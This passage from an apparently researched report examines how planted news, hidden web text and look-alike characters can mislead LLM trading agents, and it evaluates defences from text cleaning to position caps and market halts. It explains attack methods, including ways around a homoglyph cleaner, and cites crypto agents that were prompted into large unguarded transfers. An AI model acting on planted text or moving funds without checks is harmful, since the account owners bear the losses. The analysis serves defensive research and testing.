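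Seven of the 15 designs have usable public code, which Wang and Saxena compared with the papers. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, examine each release three times and cite the lines that supported its ratings. The code received the same rating as the paper in 39 of 63 cases, a better one in 21 and a worse one in three. The model had already seen the papers' ratings, which may have increased agreement.

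Four releases lacked a component that their paper or documentation describes, such as the risk agent in QuantAgent. Two ran LLM-written code on the user's computer without isolating it from the rest of the machine.

Papers are an unreliable guide to their own code and a worse guide to the private systems of trading firms. A rating of no credit means only that a paper does not describe a control, and a running system may still have it. Academics usually publish these designs to show that the designs can earn good returns, so they have little reason to build the checks a firm would want before risking its own money. The search also missed some agents published only in finance or language-processing venues. None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so anyone who trades with them must add code that the audit did not cover.

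The audit is more relevant to private investors who download a published design. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, and its developers have kept it current, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as the default model. But starring a project is more like bookmarking it than using it, so the count does not measure how many people have connected TradingAgents to a funded account.

### What brokers let outside agents do

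Private investors no longer need to build their own connection between an AI program and a broker. Robinhood and Interactive Brokers let customers link a program such as Claude or ChatGPT to an account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs use outside services. Wang and Saxena name Public.com as a third broker that has opened its accounts to agents.

Robinhood (2026) said in its May 27 launch statement that an agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer deposits there. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can see the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's other Robinhood accounts but cannot trade in them. It can place orders without asking for confirmation if the customer has told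 it to.

One sample request in the overview is to search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry. Another is to use news and social sentiment to argue for and against a stock. Both would have the agent read the kinds of text that outsiders can publish. Little-known companies may be especially risky because a false article about one has few genuine articles to compete with. The samples do not show what customers ask for in practice.

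Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools available to agents soon after the launch, which cover prices, positions and orders. An agent that needed news had to get it elsewhere, for example from the AI platform's own web search. The platform or the customer would then have to filter out any false reports.

The same list has one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places it. At first, agents could only buy stocks and sell the ones they held, so a false report of bad news could at worst make an agent sell stock it already owned. The Information reported that Robinhood soon added options and gave agents more data, including company earnings. Options add risk because a purchased option can lose its entire value even if the share price moves moderately.

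Robinhood has also added its own agents to the app. Finder, a comparison site, calls the service for outside agents powerful but best kept to money that customers can afford to lose. By October 2026, Robinhood's main product page, *Put institutional power to work*, said that approval of each trade was on by default. The launch statement had promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". The product page does not make clear whether the default covers outside agents as well as Robinhood's own. It also advertises an upcoming feature that will let agents research and trade continuously or on a schedule, which would be of limited use to a customer who had to approve every order.

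Interactive Brokers lets the agent draft an instruction, but the client must open it on the broker's own platform, review it and submit it, according to the company's *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*. Chmiel (2026), in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*, reported the launch on June 1 and wrote that this manual step set the broker apart from rivals that were testing fully autonomous agents.

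The broker has kept the step while expanding the service. FX News Group's *Interactive Brokers adds ChatGPT and Grok* reports that the broker added those two chatbots and instructions for options and futures. *Interactive Brokers adds MCP-compatible AI tool integration for traders* (Bulusu, July 29, 2026) reports that clients can now connect any AI tool that supports MCP.

| | Robinhood | Interactive Brokers |
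|---|---|---|
| What the agent can see | All the customer's Robinhood accounts | Account information the client authorizes |
| Who submits the order | The agent, after approval if the customer requires it | The client |
| Money the agent can trade by itself | The balance of the dedicated account | None |
| How to stop the agent | Disconnect it in the app | Revoke its access |
| Who bears the loss | The customer | The client |

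A false report could therefore lead directly to a trade at Robinhood if the customer has waived approval. At Interactive Brokers, it could only produce a misleading draft order, and the outcome would depend on how carefully the client checks it. A draft order for 50 shares shows the proposed purchase but may not show which article prompted it.

### Who answers for a bad trade

Both brokers' terms put the responsibility on the customer. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents and that customers assume all risk for the orders those agents place. It also warns that an agent may make errors or act on incomplete or outdated information, but the disclosures do not mention deliberately falsified information. Interactive Brokers tells clients to verify information independently before they trade and warns that a draft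 may not reflect what they want. These terms do not settle how a court or an arbitrator would rule in a particular dispute.

If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood's support team can compare what the agent did with what the customer asked it to do. This would expose an agent that bought the wrong stock. It would be less useful after an attack with invented news, because an agent told to trade on the news is following its instructions when it buys on a false report.

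Regulators and lawmakers have begun to pay attention to trading agents, but mostly to their effect on the market. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could set off a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the SEC 13 questions about trading agents at registered brokers, including some on "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior". As Wang and Saxena describe them, neither the warning nor the questions concern text planted for agents to read.

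The two risks are related, since a false report in a widely read feed can make many agents trade alike. A letter from lawmakers creates no obligations for brokers. The rules on market manipulation already apply to a person who spreads false news to move a price, but they do not specify what a broker must check before it lets an outside agent act on that news.

### Losses from crypto agents

Na and colleagues write that attacks on trading agents are "not hypothetical" and point to six-figure losses from agents that controlled cryptocurrency wallets. Neither of the two incidents they cite appears to involve planted news.

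The first took place in March 2025 and involved AIXBT, an AI crypto bot. According to the title of its entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, alleged fraudulent prompts entered through a dashboard led the agent to transfer 55.5 ether. A headline from the news site The Block puts the loss at $100,000 and attributes it to a hacker who had gained unauthorized access to the dashboard. That access allowed the hacker to instruct the agent directly, which an outsider who could only publish text could not have done.

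The second incident is closer to a plain error. According to a headline from the news site Cointelegraph, an AI agent belonging to an OpenAI employee "accidentally" sent $442,000 to a "beggar". Na and colleagues call it an unguarded action and list it separately from losses caused by an attacker. The word "beggar" suggests that a stranger had asked for money, so outside text may have prompted the transfer, but a plea for money is not false news about an asset.

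These classifications are based on the titles of the reports and Na and colleagues' brief summary, so a fuller account of either incident could change them. It is clearer that both losses were transfers, not trades. Someone who can make an agent send money does not need to take a position in advance or move a price. The incidents are good evidence that people have given AI agents control of large sums without adequate safeguards, but they provide little evidence about whether false news would work on an agent that trades shares.

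### Why a real case might go unnoticed

Published research on trading agents documents no confirmed case of planted news or a false filing changing a real-money trade by an LLM agent. Na and colleagues looked for real incidents to support their argument and would presumably have cited such a case if they knew of one.

No documented case links a planted text to a real trading order, but both parts have occurred separately. Barton and colleagues recorded thousands of agents trading cryptocurrencies with real money, and in February 2026 a journalist's false web page changed the answers of public chatbots.

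The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, partly because there has been little time to find one. Robinhood opened its accounts to outside agents only in May 2026. The Information noted soon afterwards that the firms involved probably could not yet judge how well agents were trading, let alone why a particular trade went wrong. Researchers have not been looking for long either. When Rizvani and colleagues searched about 25,000 papers from security and machine-learning venues in 2025, they found none that measured what manipulated news would cost a trading system driven by a language model.

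The owner of a misled agent may also have no reason to investigate. In Wang and Saxena's backtest, a single false report changed the final balance, on average, by less than an ordinary 1% move in the share price would change a typical position's value. An owner who sees a small loss, or even a gain, will probably attribute it to the market.

An investigator would need records from different companies. The broker has the order, but the AI platform may have the only record of what the agent read, and the attacker can delete the original post. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors keep each headline's source, retrieval time and original code so that investigators can look for hidden text later. They also point out that a publisher accused of planting such text could claim it was an honest mistake.

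Even when a report is a known hoax, it is hard to show that it misled an LLM agent. If a false takeover report lifts a share price, people and conventional trading programs will be buying too. An investigator would have to find the false report in the agent's input, match it to an executed order, and rerun the same model several times without the report to check that it would have decided differently. The rerun may be impossible if the provider has since replaced the model.

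Firms have little incentive to publish the results of such an investigation, and some may lack a procedure for starting one. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut down an AI model in an emergency or a protocol for reporting its failures. The survey covered banks' AI models in general, so it is only indirect evidence about trading agents.

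These obstacles are all greatest for small attacks. If a false report made hundreds of agents sell the same stock within a few minutes, the price drop would attract attention, the company would issue a denial, and regulators could look for anyone who had bet on the drop in advance. The lack of any known case is therefore some evidence that no large attack of this kind has yet succeeded, but it is almost no evidence about small ones, such as a false post that led a handful of agents to buy a stock they would otherwise have ignored.

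## Defences and the tests they have had

A defence can act on the text before the model reads it, on the model, on the source of a claim, or on the resulting trade. Researchers have tested only some of these defences, and several of the tests ran entirely in a simulated market.

| Where the defense acts | Tested | Proposed only |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Reversing look-alike letters | Removing every kind of hidden text |
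| Model | Larger and newer models | Prompts that tell the model to examine news critically |
| Source | A second source (simulation only) | Official or signed channels |
| Trade | Loss limits and automatic halts (simulation only) | Position caps, human approval |

### Cleaning the text

Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that replaces Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble before the model matches a headline to a company. It reversed every look-alike substitution in their experiment and took less than a tenth of a second per headline.

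The program recognizes only the letter pairs on its list, so an attacker could use other characters. Some of those are hard to replace safely. A vertical bar can pass for a lowercase L, but genuine headlines contain vertical bars too. The researchers found a headline in Refinitiv's data where a bar separates "J.P. Morgan" from "Software", and a program that turned every bar into an L would corrupt it.

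Hidden text needs a separate cleaning step, which the researchers did not build. A web page can hide words in several ways, such as tiny type or type in the background colour, and a cleaner that handles one may miss another. Comparing a page's code with what a browser displays would catch more kinds of hidden text, and Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors store both versions. Software could also read the displayed page as an image, but Rizvani and colleagues cite research that found this unreliable.

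Cleaning doesn't involve judging whether a story is true, so it should rarely remove genuine news, but it also cannot stop invented news.

### Why a filter cannot judge one item alone

Wang and Saxena argue that if false and true reports look alike, a filter that checks only each report's own text cannot block more false reports without also blocking more true ones.

A standard result in statistics makes this precise. Let d measure how much the features of false reports differ from those of true reports. It is 0 if both groups have the same mix of features and 1 if they have none in common. For any filter that relies on those features:

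share of false reports blocked − share of true reports blocked ≤ d

If d is 0.1, a filter that blocks 5% of true reports can block at most 15% of false ones.

The argument therefore depends on d being small, but the researchers did not measure d. Their evidence is the wording test described earlier, in which a false report of an arrest lost its effect when either its source or its urgent language was removed. True breaking news has those features too, so a filter could not simply remove them. But some false reports are easy to tell from true ones. For example, a filter with data on what each company sells could block a rumor of a drug approval for Netflix with almost no downside.

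The argument also does not apply to a filter that can check facts outside the text. If a report claims that an exchange has halted trading in a stock, market data can confirm or refute the claim within seconds. A false panel of technical indicators will conflict with the real ones. A reported arrest is harder to check because neither prices nor indicators record it, so the filter has to consult another source.

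Text filters are better suited to catching hidden instructions than invented news, because hidden instructions differ from news in form. The defenses StruQ and Jatmo are designed to stop text that tries to override a model's instructions, and invented news contains no such text.

### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena tested whether a better model would resist false news by giving three OpenAI models five of their most effective messages. They tried each message three times on each of five stocks, for 75 trials per model. Every message was labelled as adversarial. The table shows the share of decisions that changed.

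| False information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single false facts (two messages) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| A claimed shift in sentiment | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| False technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several sources that agree | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| **All trials** | **65%** | **44%** | **45%** |

GPT-4o, the larger version of GPT-4o-mini, ignored the false indicators and the claimed agreement between sources. The researchers say this is because both conflicted with the real indicators in its prompt. The false facts, which nothing in the prompt contradicted, still changed 93% of its decisions.

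GPT-5, a newer reasoning model, did not improve on GPT-4o overall. It did better against false facts and worse against everything else. The two models' averages are close only because two of the five messages were false facts. If each kind of message counted equally, the rates would be 57% for GPT-4o-mini, 32% for GPT-4o and 46% for GPT-5.

Even GPT-5's better result on false facts may not reflect skepticism. False facts did not change its decisions on Apple and Microsoft, where the researchers say it had no position, but they changed about 72% of its decisions on the other three stocks. An agent with no shares has nothing to sell after bad news, so it might hold even if it treated the report as true. Some of the changes may also be random, because the researchers could not lower GPT-5's randomness setting and they report repeated clean runs as a control only for GPT-4o-mini.

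In the labeling test described earlier, none of the 12 false event posts changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they carried an adversarial label and came after the other news. When the same posts came first and had no label, they changed 46% of its decisions, though the change of position could account for part of the difference. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was misled about equally often either way (67% with the label and 72% without). A model could therefore pass a test that labels its attacks and still fail with an ordinary-looking feed.

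These tests are small and use attacks chosen because they worked well on GPT-4o-mini, so they do not measure how often a typical false report would mislead the other models.

Later models have not been immune in tests either. In Wang and Saxena's replays of old hoaxes, GPT-5.6 Luna was as cautious about a false 2023 report of a Pentagon explosion as about the AP tweet, but it sold every time it saw the false Emulex press release. Zhang and Stadie's false articles also misled models as recent as Claude Sonnet 5.

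Wang and Saxena tried a prompt in which a risk manager urged the trader to protect its capital, which is different from telling it to check the news. Luna still sold in at least 20 of 27 cases for each false headline, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in at least 25. This is unsurprising, because selling is a natural way to protect capital after bad news. Rizvani and colleagues suggest prompting the model to examine its input critically, which would be a more relevant test, but they did not try it.

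They also warn against relying on a model's confidence to detect an attack, because hidden text made even o3, the most robust model they tested, more confident.

### Checking where a claim came from

One defence is to let an agent act only on claims from an official channel, such as a filing on EDGAR or a release with the company's digital signature. A digital signature lets a reader confirm who issued a document and that nobody has changed it since. This rule would exclude a stranger's post on X and expose a headline that someone had altered before it reached the agent.

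A signature check would not exclude a false statement by the signer because, as Wang and Saxena put it, "a signature binds origin, not truth". The false offers for Avon and Fitbit were on EDGAR, so an agent that trusted every filing there would have accepted both.

A stricter rule would accept a claim only from the company it concerns. That would have excluded both false offers, which came from supposed bidders, but it would also make the agent ignore a genuine hostile bid until the target responded. It would not protect against a company that lies about itself. Early reports of true events often lack an official statement. The researchers did not test an official-channel rule, so it is unclear how much genuine news an agent would miss.

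Another approach is to wait until a second, independent source confirms the story. Several outlets can repeat one hoax, as they did with the false Litecoin release, so a useful check would trace each report to its origin and count the origins. Checking only the outlet's name would be weaker, and Wang and Saxena note that it would probably have passed all four hoaxes they replayed, which came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

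*TrustTrade* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system in which several language models gather information separately and a scoring step favors the claims on which they agree. This can remove a fact that one model made up, but if all the models read the same false report, they may all repeat it. The system's backtests on Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia measured returns and drawdown, so they don't show whether it would stop planted news.

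Wang and Saxena tested corroboration in their simulated market. With 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, a false headline lowered the price by 9.6% on average. When every agent required a second source, the price fell by only 0.1%. This result follows from the setup, because the simulation never supplied a second source for the false story.

In a more informative version of the test, the check failed for some agents. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. When it failed for a quarter of 800 agents, the market crashed in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. About 200 agents acted on the headline in each case. Corroboration can therefore protect an agent's owner from a bad decision, but the market can still crash if enough other agents skip the check or accept a copied story as confirmation.

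### What waiting costs

Waiting for confirmation costs money when the news is true and the price moves before the agent acts. Suppose that waiting always exposes a false report. Let p be the share of unconfirmed reports that are false, L the loss from acting on a false one, and c the profit lost by waiting on a true one. Waiting pays if:

p × L > (1 − p) × c

As an illustration, suppose acting on a false report loses 5% of a $16,000 position ($800), and waiting on a true one costs 0.2% ($32). Waiting then loses less on average if more than about 4% of unconfirmed reports are false. If waiting cost 1% ($160), that threshold would rise to about 17%.

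Wang and Saxena object to extra checks because they add delay. That is a serious problem for an agent like theirs, which they built for speed. It matters less for TradingAgents, which takes about four minutes to decide and could run a check alongside its other work. The program that Rizvani and colleagues built trades at the next market open, so it could check the evening's news without delaying an order.

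A short wait would not catch every hoax, however, since a company may take hours to deny a false report.

### Limiting the trade

A position cap limits how much an agent can trade on an unconfirmed claim, even if the agent doesn't recognize that the claim is false. In Wang and Saxena's backtest, a cap of 10% of the agent's $20,000 buying power would have reduced its trade on a bullish message from about $16,000 to $2,000. If the price then fell by 10%, the owner would lose $200 instead of about $1,600.

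The planted message may still change HOLD to BUY, so the attack success rate could stay the same. The cap's benefit appears only in the size of the trade and the loss.

The cap would have to cover all unconfirmed news about a company together. If it applied to each news item separately, eight false posts about the same stock could bring the total back to $16,000. The cap would also have to apply to sales, because an agent that already owns a stock can lose money by selling it after a false report. The drawback is that the agent can make only small trades on true news until someone confirms it. Wang and Saxena propose requiring stronger evidence for larger trades, but they did not measure how this would affect attacks or returns.

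Human approval brings back the pause that an automated agent removes. Wang and Saxena recommend a second approval signal for large or urgent orders, much as many financial firms require two people to authorize a payment. Approval could also be combined with a cap, so that the agent trades up to, say, $2,000 by itself and asks its owner only about larger orders. To be useful, the request would have to show the news behind the trade and where that news came from. The studies of trading agents did not test how often people would reject an order based on false news.

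### Automatic halts

Some limits can work without a decision by a person or a language model. Wang and Saxena tested two in their simulated market. One stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. The other blocked new orders from all agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall. The wording of planted text cannot override these rules, because they respond only to prices and positions.

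With 400 agents, the loss limit reduced the average fall after the false headline from 9.6% to 3.6%, and the freeze reduced it to 1.1%. The loss limit was less effective because agents sold in response to the headline before they had lost anything.

The result also depended on the loss limit halting agents' trading without selling their shares. When the researchers replaced it with a stop-loss, which sells automatically after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger more sales by other agents.

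The freeze sometimes stopped trading even when there was no shock. In an hour, it did so an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. The Gemini halts would take up about 24 minutes of the hour. A less sensitive trigger reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

These halts protect the market better than they protect an individual owner. If a false report misleads only one agent, its sale will barely move the price of a large stock and will not trigger a halt. Existing rules leave a similar gap. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and the European rule RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. A $16,000 order from an account with $20,000 of buying power could be within every credit limit even if it were based entirely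 on a false report.

### How to compare defenses

The share of attacks that still succeed is not enough to judge a defense, because a defense that blocks all news also blocks all planted news. Suppose 10 of 1,000 market-moving reports are false. One filter blocks 9 of the false reports and 20% of the true ones, while another blocks 6 of the false reports and 1% of the true ones. The first filter blocks three more false reports, but it also blocks 198 true ones, compared with about 10 for the second.

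Wang and Saxena propose comparing defences at the same false-positive rate. A tester would adjust each filter until it blocked, say, 5% of genuine news, then measure how many attacks still succeeded. Repeating this at several rates would show each filter's trade-off between stopping attacks and blocking genuine news.

The researchers' protocol measures false positives on clean runs, which may contain only routine news. A defence that ignored every dramatic report would look harmless on those runs, even though it would also ignore a real arrest or takeover. The test should therefore pair each false report with a true report of the same kind.

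This gap also affects the best result so far, in which a team of agents with a central aggregator cut attack success to 9%. Wang and Saxena put the team's false-positive rate at about zero because, without an attack, it made the same decisions as the single agent on all eight stocks. Even if those eight decisions were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 31%. The match also does not show whether the team would have acted on a true report of an arrest.

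An agent can also look robust because it rarely trades. One that always chose HOLD would have an attack success rate of zero. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *TraderBench*, which tested 12 models on cryptocurrency prices. Each model traded on the real prices and on three manipulated versions, one of which contained false signals aimed at common trading strategies. Seven models scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 on all four versions. The researchers infer that these models probably traded very little or bought and held, so manipulating the prices had little effect on their decisions. Gemma3-27B, which traded actively, had the highest score on real prices, 62.7, but fell to 34.2 when the researchers added random noise.

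That experiment altered prices rather than news, but the same problem can arise in tests of planted text. Wang and Saxena checked whether their aggregated team was merely passive, and found that without an attack it traded as often as the single agent. But each traded only one of the eight stocks, so an agent that never traded would have matched the single agent on the other seven. A stronger test would use days when the agent makes several purchases and sales without an attack, and would report how often it trades on true news with the defence on.

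The attacks in the test also need to adapt to the defense. Wang and Saxena's protocol replays a fixed set of messages, but a real attacker could rewrite a message after learning what a filter blocks. The cleaning program that stopped every Cyrillic look-alike would score perfectly on a fixed test of those letters, but an attacker could still get past it with a vertical bar.
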